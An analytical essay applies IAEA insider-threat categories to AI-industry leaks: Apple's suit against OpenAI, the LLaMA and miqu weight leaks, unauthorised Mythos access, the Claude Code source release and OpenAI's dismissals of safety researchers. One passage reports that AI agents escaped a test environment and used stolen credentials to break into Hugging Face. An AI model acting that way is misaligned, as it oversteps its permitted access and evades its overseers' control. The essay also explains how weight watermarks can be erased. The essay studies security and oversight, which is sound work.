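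Someone who copies files innocently and decides to use them only after changing jobs is harder to classify. They did nothing malicious while they had authorised access, and they no longer have it. Under the nuclear definitions, they are an external adversary who already has the files. The old employer can still sue, because employment contracts often require people to return documents when they leave.

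The dates when Ling saved and opened the files could show which description fits him. Mercor offered to have him destroy the files, which would have prevented further use but might also have destroyed that evidence. Cohen gave a similar explanation for her copying, and there is no evidence that she used the material either. The timing, the deletions and the unfamiliar industries counted against her.

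### Apple's claims about Chang Liu

Apple sued OpenAI on July 10, 2026, along with Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan, two OpenAI employees who had come from Apple. It also sued io Products, a hardware start-up that OpenAI had bought for about $6.5 billion. The dispute concerns devices, not AI models. In its complaint, Apple (2026) lists circuit designs, product plans, manufacturing methods, test data and supplier arrangements. The item closest to AI is data on building AI features into Apple's own hardware.

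Liu worked on the iPhone's electrical systems and left Apple on January 22, 2026, after eight years. Apple alleges that he ignored its requests to schedule an exit interview and confirm that he had returned his equipment, and that he kept at least one work laptop. Within hours of leaving, he allegedly told Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, a colleague still at Apple, "I still have another computer."

Around February 9, he discovered that a flaw in Apple's login system still let him open its network storage. "LOL," he wrote to Peng, calling it "so funny". Apple says he downloaded dozens of confidential files over the next several weeks while he was developing hardware for OpenAI. They included a presentation on how Apple makes and tests its circuit boards and a compilation of more than a thousand pages. The flaw affected a few other people, but Apple says it found no evidence in its logs that any of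 them took files.

Peng allegedly kept Liu informed about current projects and supplier choices. Apple says he used her work computer, sent her links to confidential documents, advised her on copying files "to avoid trouble with the security team", and told her which material to study for her own interview at OpenAI. Peng joined OpenAI in April 2026, and Apple has not sued her. Much of Apple's evidence comes from messages the two left on company laptops.

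### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded publicly on August 3 in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026). It denied having or wanting any of Apple's trade secrets and published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for help after he had left. In late January, a former colleague who was copying Liu's old files for the team asked him about a product decision. The colleague sent more technical questions in February and March, and Liu replied with explanations and the names of people and folders that might help. Another person on the March thread called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to be removed.

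These messages make Liu's continued contact with Apple look more innocent. But no one in them asks him to download dozens of files, and they do not explain why he would send links to Peng.

According to OpenAI, Apple now blames "residual access" for what happened. OpenAI replied that this problem is common, that Apple causes it by failing to cut off access for people who leave, and that former employees may still have access to files they do not want or know about. This could explain documents left in a personal account, but it is a weaker explanation for someone who, as Apple alleges, found a way into the network 18 days after leaving and chose files to download.

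The companies also disagree about whether Apple warned OpenAI before suing. Apple says it wrote to OpenAI in February and received no answer. OpenAI says Apple's lawyer confused two people's names and never raised the specific claims in the lawsuit. Emails that OpenAI published show that the lawyer wrote to its general counsel about former Apple employees keeping confidential information. He then mistakenly sent the general counsel a message thanking one of those employees for a phone call. After the general counsel complained to Apple, the lawyer apologised and Apple confirmed that his firm represented it. OpenAI says Apple did not follow up before suing. OpenAI therefore had a general warning while Liu was allegedly still downloading files, though the warning may not have named him.

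### Using access after leaving

The IAEA's definition of an insider requires authorised access. Apple says it prohibits former employees from using its network storage, so the flaw let Liu log in without authorisation. If Apple's account is correct, he was an external adversary when he downloaded the files, although he had an insider's knowledge of which folders mattered and whom to ask.

The laptop is harder to classify. Apple had issued it to Liu, and he presumably had permission to use it until he left. If he already planned to use it to access Apple's files when he left, he took it as an active non-violent insider. If he forgot to return it and thought of using it only that evening, he was already an outsider. His message to Peng suggests that he had a plan within hours of leaving, but it doesn't show when he made the plan.

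A former employee can become an insider again if the company gives them permission, as it might a contractor. Liu's former colleagues asked him for explanations, but they probably had no authority to restore his access, and their requests certainly did not cover downloading files for OpenAI.

Peng was still an insider. She was a passive insider if she only told Liu about Apple's projects, and an active non-violent insider if she also let him use her computer or secretly copied files. *OpenAI engineer's 'LOL' moment set stage for legal fight with Apple* (Gurman, 2026) reports that the suit alleges she helped obtain information through her laptop, which would make her active. Either way, she would have colluded with Liu, an external adversary.

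### Parts and code names in job interviews

Tan spent 24 years at Apple and led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. He left in February 2024, helped found io Products and became OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple alleges that he used the code names of unreleased products to question job candidates who still worked at Apple. One candidate took screenshots and downloaded files about a secret project hours before an interview in which Tan asked about it.

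OpenAI also allegedly asked candidates to bring "actual parts", including batteries and circuit boards, for "show and tell". One candidate was surprised that people had done so and said he "didn't know we could take those from the office". OpenAI allegedly asked for prototypes and design files too, which might reveal more than parts from a phone already on sale, since anyone can take such a phone apart. Apple also says that before recruits resigned, Tan and his colleagues gave them an internal Apple document on its security checks for departing staff.

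In xAI's case, Judge Rita Lin held that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law. Asking for a prototype goes further, because the candidate has to take something from the employer. OpenAI says Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information, but it did not address the alleged requests for parts in its August reply.

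Apple separately alleges that OpenAI got an Apple metal-finishing partner to carry out a secret Apple process by misleading the partner into thinking that Apple had agreed.

| Person or company | What Apple alleges | Category if the allegation is true |
|---|---|---|
| Tan before he left Apple | Emailed himself information about suppliers | Active non-violent insider |
| Tan at OpenAI | Asked Apple staff for parts and product plans | External adversary |
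| Candidates who secretly took parts or copied files | Brought or prepared them for interviews | Active non-violent insiders |
| Candidates who spoke from memory | Revealed plans for unreleased products | Passive insiders if they knew what OpenAI wanted |
| Metal-finishing partner | Used Apple's process for OpenAI after OpenAI misled it | Unwitting insider |

Tan, who emailed the information to himself, is an active insider only if he meant to use it against Apple. A candidate who believed that Apple allowed staff to take parts out of the office would be an unwitting insider. The metal-finishing partner is an insider because the IAEA's definition includes vendors with authorised access to sensitive information.

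### Eleven more people and the court's orders

In August 2026, Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI. It called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Former employees who secretly copied files to use at OpenAI would be active non-violent insiders, but Apple's accusation could also cover people who merely forgot to delete old documents, and they would not be.

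OpenAI employs more than 400 former Apple staff, so the people Apple accuses are a small minority. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of a rival's employees is legal in California. He thought OpenAI would have a problem if those employees had brought confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

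On October 13, the court ordered OpenAI to produce some documents quickly and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. Judge Edward Davila also said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). At a hearing on October 14, the lawyers agreed to propose an order that would make the injunction unnecessary. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) reports that the defendants have agreed to a forensic inspection.

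Later that month, the court ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruiting and its employees' devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). Apple should therefore see the kind of internal evidence that xAI never obtained. The trial is set for July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026). No decision on the motion to dismiss appears to be public.

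### OpenAI's claim about an employee who returned to Apple

On October 14, 2026, OpenAI made a similar accusation about a former employee who had come from Apple and returned there after six months at OpenAI. It told the court that he had sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts, allegedly including some on June 2, his last day. The files concerned at least one unreleased device and included detailed images, manufacturing data and supplier information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Employee Sent Over 100 Confidential Files* (2026). OpenAI discovered the alleged transfers during a forensic investigation prompted by Apple's lawsuit.

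OpenAI also said it understood that he had given a presentation on its product plans to senior Apple executives. It asked for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims.

Apple replied the same day, saying it had searched for OpenAI's confidential information after OpenAI contacted it on October 9 and had found none. It had asked for more details, but OpenAI went to court instead. Apple's lawyers also said the personal phone numbers OpenAI supplied did not match the one the employee used for work at Apple, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026).

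If OpenAI's account is correct and the man took the files for Apple's benefit or his own, he was an active non-violent insider at OpenAI. OpenAI has dated only some of the transfers, so it is unclear whether the theft was abrupt or protracted. If he gave the presentation after returning to Apple, it would not make him a passive insider, because he was no longer an insider at OpenAI. Apple would be an external adversary only if it had asked for the material or knowingly accepted it. Apple's search does not show whether he took the files, because copies in his personal accounts might not appear on its systems.

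## Model weights leaked by people outside the company who had permission: LLaMA and Mistral

Nearly everyone accused in the earlier cases worked for the company whose files they took, and none is known to have taken model weights. The weights of two well-known language models leaked in 2023 and 2024, probably through people who had never worked for the developers. Someone posted Meta's LLaMA online a week after Meta began offering it to approved researchers. The French company Mistral blamed the second leak on an employee of one of its customers. Neither leak appears to have reached a court, so the evidence consists of the companies' statements and the accounts of people who handled the files.

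### How LLaMA reached 4chan

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, as a family of four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their newest models on their own servers and let outsiders use them only remotely, while Meta sent LLaMA's weights to people it had approved. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would consider requests case by case from academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories. The licence allowed only noncommercial use. Applicants filled in an online form, and Meta sent a download link to those it accepted.

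On March 3, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. With a torrent, people who download a large file also upload pieces of it to one another. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to March 2 and says the poster used the name "llamanon".

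Someone, possibly llamanon, then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The proposal, known as a pull request, was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". It also included the link to Meta's application form, apparently to mock the approval process.

Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with Meta's official version and told The Verge that they matched. Meta did not deny the leak but refused to answer The Verge's questions about where it came from. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness.

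LLaMA was the most powerful language model available to the public at the time, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta had reported that even the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, on many tests. But Meta had not trained LLaMA to hold a conversation, and getting useful answers from it took some technical skill.

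### People who passed the files on

Many people shared the files after the first post, and some of them became better known than the leaker. The best documented is Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn. He told The Verge in an interview that he had started downloading the 4chan torrent and found that it would take more than 16 hours. The files that had already arrived included a working download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. Presser used the link to download LLaMA directly from Meta's servers, then publicized it.

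Meta shut off the link within about two hours. Presser put a full copy on a cloud storage service that night and changed his download script to fetch the files from there. His GitHub page lists the total for all four model sizes as 219 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop's hard drive.

Presser did not have Meta's permission to hold the files, so he was not an insider. He wrote at the time that it might technically be illegal to use a link meant for someone else. At most he was an external adversary who exploited an existing leak. There is no evidence that he knew the leaker or had any part in the first post.

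### Takedown notices and the senators' letter

Within days of the leak, Meta was asking websites to remove copies. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users had put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On March 20, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's repository. Meta (2023) said that all or most of other users' copies of the repository also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

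Presser's repository offered a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, so removing it made the files harder to find but did not delete them. The torrent did not depend on GitHub.

The notice relied on copyright and did not mention trade secrets. A trade secret claim would have been harder, because Meta would have had to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the weights secret while sending them to outside researchers.

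Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, thought Meta had taken too few precautions. In a letter dated June 6, 2023 (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023), they put the word "leak" in quotation marks and wrote that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what safeguards it had used to stop them from passing the files on. They also asked whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers instead. Meta had not addressed any of these points in its March statement.

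The senators reasonably argued that the leak was foreseeable, since any one of the approved researchers could share the weights with everyone. But as they acknowledged elsewhere in the letter, some kinds of testing and development are difficult under their alternative, which would let researchers query the model but not hold its weights.

### Whether the leaker was an insider

Meta could probably have found out whose copy had leaked. Presser believed that Meta generated a separate download link for each approved applicant and so only had to look for the leaked link in its own list. Analytics India Magazine also reported that the leaker had exposed a unique identifier, but said the identifier was in the model itself, not the link. Neither Meta nor anyone else appears to have publicly identified the leaker.

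Presser concluded that the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee. The download link supports this, because an employee with internal access would hardly have needed one. The link is weaker evidence of who wrote the 4chan post, since Presser's download showed that it worked for anyone who had it. The person Meta approved might have forwarded it to a friend or had it stolen from an email account. Meta's remark about people circumventing the approval process doesn't help much, because it could describe the leaker, applicants who lied on the form, or everyone who used the torrent.

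| How the files could have reached 4chan | Category |
|---|---|
| An approved researcher posted them | The researcher was an active non-violent insider |
| Someone won approval with a false name or affiliation and posted them | The applicant was an active non-violent insider |
| Someone stole an approved researcher's link or files and posted them | The poster was an external adversary, and the researcher was an unwitting insider if the thief had tricked them |
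| An approved researcher gave the link to someone they knew would post it | The researcher was an active non-violent insider, in collusion with the poster |
| Someone broke into Meta's servers without help | There was no insider |

The first explanation is the simplest and fits the evidence best. Under it, the leaker would be an insider who did not work at Meta, which the IAEA's definition allows. That definition covers contractors at a nuclear plant, but they work on the operator's site, and the uranium stays there when they leave. The outside researchers, by contrast, each received a complete copy of the weights on their own computers, where Meta could not monitor it.

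The IAEA says its guidance may also be used to secure facility information that other organisations, such as regulators, hold. An approved researcher was therefore an insider at Meta only with respect to the LLaMA weights. To leak them, the researcher needed only access, one of an insider's three advantages.

An applicant who lied to get approval would also be an insider, because Meta would still have authorised the access. The IAEA recommends that nuclear operators verify applicants' identity, check their work history and qualifications, and assess their trustworthiness before granting access. A nuclear plant can do this for a few hundred employees, but it is less practical for a company that wants researchers around the world to try its model within days of an announcement.

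The leak is also harder to classify because llamanon announced it openly. But llamanon used a pseudonym, and an approved researcher would have obtained the files by accepting terms that they then ignored. That is enough deceit to classify the leaker as an active non-violent insider. The leaker may have believed that everyone should have access to AI, but that would not change the category, because the IAEA's definition of an insider refers to "intentional unauthorized acts" and so does not require ill will toward the owner.

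Meta had invited approved researchers to download LLaMA's weights, so the unauthorised act was uploading them. The leak was abrupt if the researcher uploaded everything in one torrent.

### The Mistral model called "miqu"

Ten months later, a Mistral model leaked in a similar way. Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous 4chan user linked to it the same day. According to VentureBeat, the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one test. Some people suspected Mistral of leaking it deliberately, because the company often released models without an announcement and had published its previous one as a torrent.

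Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the model. He described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning someone had shortened the numbers in the file so that the model could run on less powerful computers.

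Mensch named neither the employee nor the customer, and nobody has tested his allegation. Mistral had some reason to prefer this account to one that blamed its own staff. But he also said the copy carried a watermark, which may have let the company identify the customer it came from.

If Mensch was right, the employee was one step further from the developer than LLaMA's approved researchers, because Mistral had given access to a company, which gave it to its own staff. Mistral may not have known who those employees were. The employee still had authorised access to the weights, so the IAEA's definition of an insider applies.

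The employee would be an active non-violent insider if they knew they had no right to publish the model. They probably knew this, but it is not certain. They used a pseudonym, which suggests that they knew, although pseudonyms are normal on both sites. However, Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". An employee who thought it was free to share would fit no category.

Mistral reacted much more calmly than Meta. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and that the company seemed to have no plans to remove the files. He also used the attention to hint at a better model. His good humour suggests that the leak did Mistral little harm.

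### How a watermark helps trace a copy

A watermark is a hidden mark that distinguishes one copy of a file from another. A developer that supplies weights to ten customers can change a small fraction of the numbers differently in each copy, by too little to affect the model's answers, and record which customer received which version. If a copy appears online, the developer can compare it with those records. Alternatively, the developer can train each copy to give an odd reply to a secret phrase, then test a suspicious model by entering the phrase, without seeing the weights.

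A watermark has to survive whatever the recipient does to the file. Quantising a model, which rounds its numbers, can erase very small alterations, and so can further training. Two customers can also compare their copies to see where the files differ. Mensch did not say how Mistral's watermark worked or whether the company had used it to find the customer.

Even a watermark that survives identifies only the recipient of the copy. If fifty of a customer's employees could open the file, finding the leaker among them depends on the customer's access logs. The watermark also helps only after the leak, when the weights are already public.

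Meta does not seem to have marked individual copies of LLaMA. Di Ferrante found that the leaked files matched the official ones, which suggests that everyone received the same files. If so, the download link was probably the only thing in the torrent that connected it to a particular applicant, and a more careful leaker would have left the link out.

### Why leaked weights cannot be recalled

The IAEA's guide lists locating and recovering stolen nuclear material among the measures a plant should plan for. If the authorities recover the material, the thief no longer has it, but recovering one copy of a weights file does not remove any other copies.

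Meta closed the leaked link within hours and GitHub removed hundreds of repositories, but anyone who had finished downloading the model could run it on their own computer without connecting to Meta, so the company could not switch it off. The senators also pointed out that when people find a way to abuse a model, a company can update the version on its own servers but not the copies that others hold.

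The model also soon became easier to run. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that one user ran the largest version on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that people can rent by the hour, and that the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop.

Meta's later releases limited the damage more than the takedown notices did. Meta said after the leak that it would continue its open research, according to Fortune (2023). In July 2023, less than five months after the 4chan post, it released the weights of Llama 2 in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Meta's *Llama 2* page offered them to individuals, researchers and businesses of all sizes, although users still had to request a download link. People then had little reason to want the leaked LLaMA, because a better successor was available legally and for commercial use.

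Mistral published the weights of some models both before and after the miqu leak. It withheld the weights of its strongest model, Mistral Large, at launch in February 2024, but released those of Mixtral 8x22B that April. Meta's and Mistral's releases don't show that the leaks changed either company's policy, since both already favoured openness. A leak would do much more harm to a company that never meant to publish its weights, and later releases would not reduce that harm.

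### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

An outsider's access can also be misused without anyone copying the weights. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model Mythos to about 40 companies because it feared that hackers could use the model to find and exploit software flaws. The restriction was meant to give those companies a head start on fixing such flaws.

Bloomberg reported on April 21 that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos without permission. According to a Reuters report in Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the limited release and had used the model regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026) says they entered through a computer system reserved for Anthropic's outside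 vendors. According to The Next Web, someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor appears to have been involved, and the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating the report but did not confirm that the access had taken place. It said it had no evidence that the group had reached anything beyond the vendor's environment. No result of the investigation appears to be public, so the unauthorised use is still an allegation. A live demonstration is fairly strong evidence for it, but the contractor's role is less certain.

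The contractor's employee would be an insider for the same reason as LLaMA's approved researchers. If the employee knowingly let the group in, they were an active non-violent insider colluding with external adversaries. If the group tricked the employee into giving up a login, they were an unwitting insider.

The terms for theft are harder to apply here. Nobody has alleged that the group copied the weights, and it obtained only the model's answers. Regular use over days or weeks resembles protracted theft, except that the group was not accumulating pieces of the model. Anthropic could also end the access by closing an account, while Meta could not end access to LLaMA once the files were on other people's computers.

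Fortune (2026) nevertheless called the incident a leak. It quoted David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that something like this "was bound to happen". His reasoning also applies to LLaMA, because even if a developer approves only a few dozen organisations, everyone in them who can reach the model is an insider.

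### The accidental release of Claude Code's source

Three weeks before the Mythos report, Anthropic accidentally published some of its own source code. On March 31, 2026, it released a routine update to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the update included an internal debugging file that pointed to an archive of the tool's full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. The archive contained nearly 2,000 files. Chaofan Shou quickly found it, and within hours other people had copied the code across GitHub.

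The code was for the software around the Claude model, which gives the model instructions for using other programs and limits what it does. It did not include the weights of any Claude model. A competitor could learn from the code how Claude Code worked and which features Anthropic was preparing.

Anthropic told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, that the release was due to "human error, not a security breach". Roy Paz, an outside security researcher, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release checks, which Anthropic denied. According to Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, Boris Cherny, an engineer who works on Claude Code, also called it a developer's error but blamed the process rather than the individual. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025,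 which gives his view some support.

Anthropic had no more success than Meta in getting its files back. In its takedown notice, Anthropic named one repository and nearly 100 copies of it. Like Meta, it also stated that most of the other copies infringed, and GitHub removed about 8,100 repositories. Ars Technica reported that these included legitimate copies of code Anthropic had deliberately made public. The removal was later reversed, and the leaked code continued to spread.

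The leak affected Anthropic much as a theft would have, but its cause fits none of the insider categories. The employee responsible had authorised access and released the code by accident, and no adversary had tricked anyone into releasing it. Shou publicised the file instead of quietly using it. If a rival had found it first and secretly taken the code, the employee would have been an unwitting insider. Rivals may well have studied the copies that circulated later, but by then anyone could download the code.

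## Employees accused only of sharing information: the OpenAI dismissals of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI has twice dismissed researchers amid allegations that they shared sensitive information with outsiders who work on AI safety, first in April 2024 and again in the autumn of 2026. It has not publicly accused any of them of downloading files in bulk or helping a rival, so they look like the best candidates so far for the passive category, which covers people who only pass on information. Neither dispute appears to have reached a court, and most of the detail comes from the researchers.

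### Three dismissals in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three people for violating its policies on sensitive information. It said an internal investigation had found that they went outside company procedures and broke "the trust essential to our work". OpenAI did not say what kind of information was involved (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the three had allegedly shared material with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The Journal and Bloomberg identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

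Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a hack that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI let two outside groups examine internal records of the hack: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Korbak was METR's technical contact.

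On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Each also posted the reason OpenAI had given for their dismissal, and the three reasons differ.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was still developing its policies while the work went on.

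Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working on commitments by several AI companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

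Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, a reason that did not involve outsiders. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She said the executive's messages appeared in her own inbox, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

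If Wang's account is accurate, she fits no category, because she opened the message by mistake. She would be an active insider if she had secretly read the executive's mail to use it against the company. OpenAI should be able to check her account, since her request to IT and her message to the executive probably left records. Her situation resembles the "residual access" that OpenAI had described as a common problem in August, while defending itself against Apple.

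OpenAI replied on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called the policies "clear" in the statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), but did not say which ones the researchers had violated. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR. It told NPR that the violations went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator, which suggests this work was at least part of the complaint.

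Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three had spoken publicly about AI risk in September, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. The timing makes the accusation somewhat plausible, but such views were common at the company. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about slowing the development of the most advanced AI.

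### The Signal chats

Later in October, the Wall Street Journal reported on the investigation. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarised the report, OpenAI had been looking for the source of The Information's September 1 article about its new model Astra. The article concerned a design that reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people.

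That month, OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and then to show their Signal chats. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. It found that chats with Greenblatt had disappearing messages turned on, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

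Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because some people use them for every conversation and either person in a Signal chat can turn them on. An employee who leaked could use the setting to hide it, but an innocent employee who uses it loses the best proof that they were careful.

The three deny being the source for The Information's article, which they say undermined their own efforts to limit such designs across the industry. OpenAI did not accuse them of being the source in its October statements. They also deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. The letter mentions rumours about a shared board-level memo, but they say OpenAI never raised that allegation with them.

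The recipient's identity is therefore uncertain. The first reports pointed to an organisation that evaluates models, which fits METR, while later ones named a researcher at Redwood. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. On October 29, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They set a November 13 deadline, but no answer appears to be public.

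The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside groups that would assess its models and safeguards. The programme's protocols include a section on discussions with employees, and the researchers had asked for clear rules on this subject.

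### Aschenbrenner's memo in 2024

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, as The Information reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Little is known about what Izmailov allegedly disclosed, but Aschenbrenner later described his own case in detail.

He said that he had written a brainstorming memo, removed the confidential information, and shared it with three outside researchers about six months before he lost his job. The only part OpenAI identified as confidential was a line about planning for AGI in 2027–2028, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI #8*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

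The readers probably learned little from the line. In July 2023, OpenAI had publicly set a four-year goal of learning to control AI far more capable than people, so outsiders could already guess that it was planning for such systems by about 2027. But that goal was not an internal forecast, and OpenAI may have objected to the line because it confirmed the guess.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that it fired him, instead of giving him a warning, because of a memo he had earlier sent to board members. The memo warned that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. In June 2024 Mowshowitz wrote that he had seen no denials of Aschenbrenner's claims. The following month an OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and disputed his description of the company's security.

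The two sides therefore disagree about why OpenAI fired him, but there is little dispute that he shared the memo.

### Whether the recipients were adversaries

The researchers were passive insiders only if they gave information to an adversary with a malicious purpose and knew of that purpose. Both conditions apply even when the information itself is the adversary's target.

Aschenbrenner's readers do not seem to meet the first condition, a malicious purpose. They were researchers reading a colleague's ideas, and OpenAI has not publicly alleged that they wanted to steal anything. If they had no such purpose, Aschenbrenner could not have known of one, so the second condition fails too. Even if one reader had worked for a rival, Aschenbrenner would not have been a passive insider, because he shared a document instead of speaking from memory. In that case, he would have been an active insider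 if he had hidden what he was doing and meant to help the rival.

METR is even harder to describe as an adversary, because OpenAI had invited it to examine records. Like the outside researchers whom Meta approved to use LLaMA, METR's staff were insiders with respect to those records. If Korbak told them more than he should have, he went beyond the agreed limits of a legitimate exchange.

Greenblatt's position is less clear. OpenAI had let Redwood researchers see records of the Hugging Face hack, but that permission probably did not extend to the design of Astra. If an employee described the design to him, OpenAI lost control of a valuable secret. The employee would be a passive insider only if Greenblatt wanted the secret for a malicious purpose, such as supplying it to a competitor, and the employee knew this. OpenAI has not alleged this, and no such allegation appears in the published reports.

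Good motives do not decide every case, as the LLaMA leak showed. An employee who knowingly helped an outsider publish a secret design could be a passive insider, even if both wanted to warn the public. The case would be different if the outsider published only the conclusion that a model's reasoning was becoming harder to monitor. That might embarrass the company, but a competitor could not use it to build anything.

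### The case for treating any disclosure as a breach

A company can reasonably treat an unauthorised disclosure as a security breach even when the recipient is friendly. Once an outsider knows a design, the company no longer controls who else learns it. The outsider may have a poorly protected phone or later take a job at a rival. If a foreign intelligence service stole the design from that phone, the employee who shared it could be an unwitting insider.

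Motives are also hard to verify, since an employee who is selling secrets can claim to be consulting a safety expert. OpenAI has stressed that its safety teams see internal research that requires a high degree of trust. A company that overlooks informal disclosures also weakens its legal position, because a defendant can more easily argue, as Linwei Ding's lawyers did, that the company was too careless for its information to count as a trade secret.

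These are good reasons to have a strict rule and to dismiss people who knowingly break it, but weaker reasons to dismiss someone who did not know the limits. Korbak and colleagues say they followed the norms of the time, while OpenAI says its policies were clear. No one can tell who is right without seeing the policies and the specific violations.

### What California law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It protects employees of companies that develop the most advanced models if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That description probably fits at least Korbak and Balesni.

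The act bars a company from punishing such an employee for certain reports or using a contract to prevent those reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

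The protection also depends on who receives the report. The act lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and fellow safety staff with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list outside safety groups or journalists.

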